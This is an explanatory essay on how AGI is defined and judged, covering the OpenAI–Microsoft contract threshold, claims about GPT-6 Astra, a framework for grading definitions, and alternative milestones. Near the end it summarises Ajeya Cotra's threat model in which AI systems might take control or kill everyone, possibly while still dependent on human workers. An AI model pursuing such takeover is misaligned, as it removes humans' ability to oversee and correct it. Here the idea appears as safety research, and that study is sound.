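The figure seems to come from the investors' contracts. A 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, gives the most that Microsoft could receive for each investment: $20 billion for the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion for $2 billion in 2021, and $60 billion for $10 billion in 2023. These add up to $92 billion, and other early investors may account for the rest. If Microsoft had invested twice as much on the same terms, its part of the threshold would have been $184 billion, even if the technology were the same. The $60 billion limit also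 rose by 20% a year from January 2025. If the threshold rose with it, the amount required for AGI increased by $12 billion that month.

This version, as reported, depends on a system's ability to generate profits. Accountants can audit profits already earned, which seems much easier than checking "most economically valuable work", but a system might have the ability years before the money arrives, so somebody would have to forecast its earnings. A rule based on earned profits would have protected Microsoft for a long time, since OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

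The Decoder describes the profits as an addition to the requirement to outperform humans, and the phrase "only when" also makes them necessary but not sufficient. The iPhone, Gary Marcus's example, would therefore meet the profit condition and still not be AGI. The condition makes sense as a payment term because it keeps Microsoft's rights in place until its investment can pay off in full. But under this condition, a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away might not count as AGI.

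### A panel, then a calendar

OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would verify any claim it made to have reached AGI. Several of Microsoft's rights depended on the outcome. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to offering OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud, until AGI. The companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. It could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI.

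The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, although OpenAI could still choose when to declare AGI. The announcement didn't specify what evidence the panel would see, who would sit on it or who would choose its members. In commercial arbitration, each side often appoints one arbitrator and those two pick a third. The announcement also didn't define AGI or mention the $100 billion, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the experts would assess an AI system or OpenAI's accounts.

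The 2030 date limited the harm a wrong verdict could do. If the panel had mistakenly verified AGI in the middle of 2029, Microsoft would have lost its research rights about eighteen months early.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. The companies kept the term in their contract anyway, and in February 2026 they said that the definition and the process were unchanged.

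Two months later they replaced the question with dates and amounts. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and runs through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks*, citing The Information, puts that total at $38 billion. Willison concludes from this wording that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. The terms no longer depend on AGI and can be checked against dates and payment records.

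There is little evidence that the companies found the clause unworkable. The immediate reason for the new deal was reportedly that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might break their contract. Aguilera Briones points out that the public documents don't explain the change or specify whether the panel still has any function.

The trial in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI didn't clarify the definition either. Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. But The Information reported that the trial hardly dealt with AGI directly, and that the judge told jurors the case was about broken promises rather than technology. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

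### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

No panel examined the claims about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day decide that AGI was created at "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". He was predicting future opinion, so no current test result could contradict him.

Brockman had been more specific a few months earlier, when R&D World quoted him as saying that he was "70 to 80% there" and that within a couple of years AI would manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Some of OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that it hasn't reached that level. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows that involve several applications, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests system administration and programming. But designers make such tests hard on purpose, and a fair comparison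 would need people's scores on the same tasks.

Before Astra came out, Jensen Huang had also claimed that AGI existed. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an AI agent would qualify if it created an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%. An app's success depends partly on luck, so if a million agents each released one, a single hit would be weak evidence of the ability of the agent that made it.

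The ARC Prize Foundation, whose games gave Astra its most famous score, replied that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its president, Greg Kamradt, said the foundation had made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, unlike most workplaces. The foundation took this position before any system did well, so nobody can fairly accuse it of changing its standard afterwards.

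Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, objected to how OpenAI reported its results. Live Science reports that a draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published page gave 99.9%. These figures match ARC Prize's results with OpenAI's adapter at "max" and "high" reasoning effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the higher-scoring setting. The difference is too small to matter here, but the same practice could help a weaker system pass a threshold.

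OpenAI also changed Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Artificial Analysis measured 51% on its own test. The two tests aren't equivalent, and Astra did much better than the previous model on both. But if a gate allowed a rate of at most 5% without naming the test, Astra would pass on OpenAI's figures and fail on the independent one.

The table compares Astra with ten possible definitions or thresholds.

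| Definition or threshold | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks | Pass | Whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks, such as the expert mathematics on which Astra scored 98% |
| "Emerging AGI" on Google DeepMind's scale | Pass | The scale's designers already put ChatGPT at this level in 2023 |
| "Competent AGI" on the same scale | Not measured | Nobody has compared Astra with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks |
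| 80% on ARC-AGI-3 (a hypothetical threshold) | Pass with OpenAI's adapter, fail with the standard harness | 99.9% and 62.7% |
| OpenAI's charter | Not measured | No test covers most economically valuable work |
| The reported $100 billion in profits | Fail if OpenAI must have earned them, not measured if the ability is enough | OpenAI had expected no annual profit until 2029 |
| 100% on the psychometric definition | Not measured | There seems to be no official score for any model newer than GPT-5 |
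| The Forecasting Research Institute's definition | Not measured | It covers every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Metaculus's "weakly general AI" | Not measured | Nobody seems to have tested Astra on all four conditions |
| "Baby AGI" on the AAI scale | Not measured | The test battery doesn't exist yet |

Astra clearly passes only the two least demanding definitions, and nobody has done the measurement for six of the ten. A missing measurement doesn't count as a fail, but other evidence can still make one verdict more likely. For example, the best Remote Labor Index score in July was 15.8%, so Astra would need an enormous improvement over earlier models to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

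### Judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones's framework, DAF-AGI, evaluates definitions of AGI instead of AI systems. It grades each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Testability: whether competent people could run a test and agree on the result.
- Generality: whether the definition requires breadth that nobody can narrow after seeing how a system performs.
- Autonomy: whether it specifies the role of autonomy. A definition that explicitly doesn't require any can still get a high grade.
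- Comparison: whether it specifies exactly which people or what standard the system must match.
- Stability: whether old results keep their meaning when the test changes.

| Type of definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
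| Levels (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning new skills (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones doesn't combine the grades into a total, because a total would hide the differences between definitions. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies a pass, who can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rules. The audit is not graded, because a definition isn't wrong just because its author gains from it.

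For the AGI clause, the audit would show that OpenAI initially had both an interest in the verdict and the power to make it. Verification moved to an outside panel in 2025, but the public has no way to appeal. Aguilera Briones adds that the two companies could renegotiate their own threshold, while a government that relies on someone else's definition may have no say when that definition changes.

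Aguilera Briones demonstrates the framework on the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could pass only under the first type of definition. It couldn't be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing human workers across the economy, and the other three definitions didn't support it. The psychometric definition also refers to "a well-educated adult", but it covers the full range of that person's mental abilities, while the claim requires a system to outperform the person only on many tasks.

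Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and assigned every grade, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would assign the same grades. Aguilera Briones also put together the definition with the worst grades from common formulations. A real supporter of that approach might have written a definition that specified the tasks and the comparison group, and received better grades.

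The psychometric and skill-learning definitions have identical grades. This hardly mattered in 2025, because neither definition supported the claim. But Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with the adapter is nearly perfect, and its psychometric score might be much lower. If the two definitions now give different results, the grades give no reason to prefer either one.

### Is AGI a milestone at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that announcing AGI should change nothing, whichever definition the announcement uses. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons, whose explosions were unmistakable and had immediate effects. AGI has no such visible moment, they argue, and even a very capable system would transform the economy only gradually, because companies would need to develop products, retrain staff and reorganize their work. That process took decades with electricity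 and computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. An AI system that can plan a company's spending can't move money until someone gives it access to the accounts, so people can still limit what it does after it passes a test. They conclude that people care about AGI for its effects but have to define it by properties of the system, which are a poor guide to those effects. If so, we could identify AGI only in hindsight. Brockman's remark about looking back in a few years fits this view well.

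The OpenAI contract is a partial counterexample. While the clause was in force, Microsoft could have lost valuable rights immediately after a declaration of AGI, regardless of the system's effect on the economy. But lawyers wrote that consequence into the contract and could remove it. The argument about slow adoption is also weaker for AI companies, which can use a new system for their own research as soon as they have built it.

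Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, thinks people should forecast different milestones for different purposes. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she rejects the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI, partly because it couldn't run a profitable vending machine. But she finds the argument over the label uninteresting and tries to avoid using it. For her own work, she proposes the milestone of a "self-sufficient AI population", a group of AI systems that could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely if every human died.

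Such systems would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and construct the buildings that house them. Eventually they would need new inventions to deal with shortages and changes in the environment. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. The milestone is relevant to the danger that concerns her because AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. She warns against waiting for it before adopting safety measures, since AI systems might take control while they still depend on human workers.

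Cotra's milestone is more vivid than "virtually all cognitive tasks", and two people who disagree about it clearly disagree about the future rather than about what a word means. But it is harder to verify, because nobody can remove all the humans to test it. She also expects a period when people still do a few jobs and it isn't clear whether the machines could manage without them. Evaluators could test parts of the milestone, for example by seeing whether machines can run a chip factory for a month with no people on site, but the factory would still depend on suppliers who employ people.

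The best argument for keeping a single threshold is that separate milestones can all be passed without any one system being general. Suppose one program can do a firm's accounts, another can negotiate with its suppliers and a third can plan its deliveries. Each has passed a milestone, but none can alone handle a late shipment that requires a new delivery date, a discount and a corrected invoice. Only a threshold that one system must meet across many kinds of work can distinguish these programs from a system that does all three jobs.

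A single threshold also makes it harder to choose a convenient test afterwards. With a dozen milestones, a company can advertise the ones it has passed, and governments that want to act together must first agree which one matters. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that shared definitions can help audits and protections work across borders, and that they save small countries the expense of writing their own.

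The point about generality is convincing, but it supports having one milestone for breadth, which could exist alongside Cotra's. The argument about coordination works only if the parties accept both the threshold and the judge in advance. That seems unlikely for AGI in general, but a few governments might manage it for one purpose, such as deciding when to inspect an AI company. They would need to assign the testing to people who gain nothing from either verdict.
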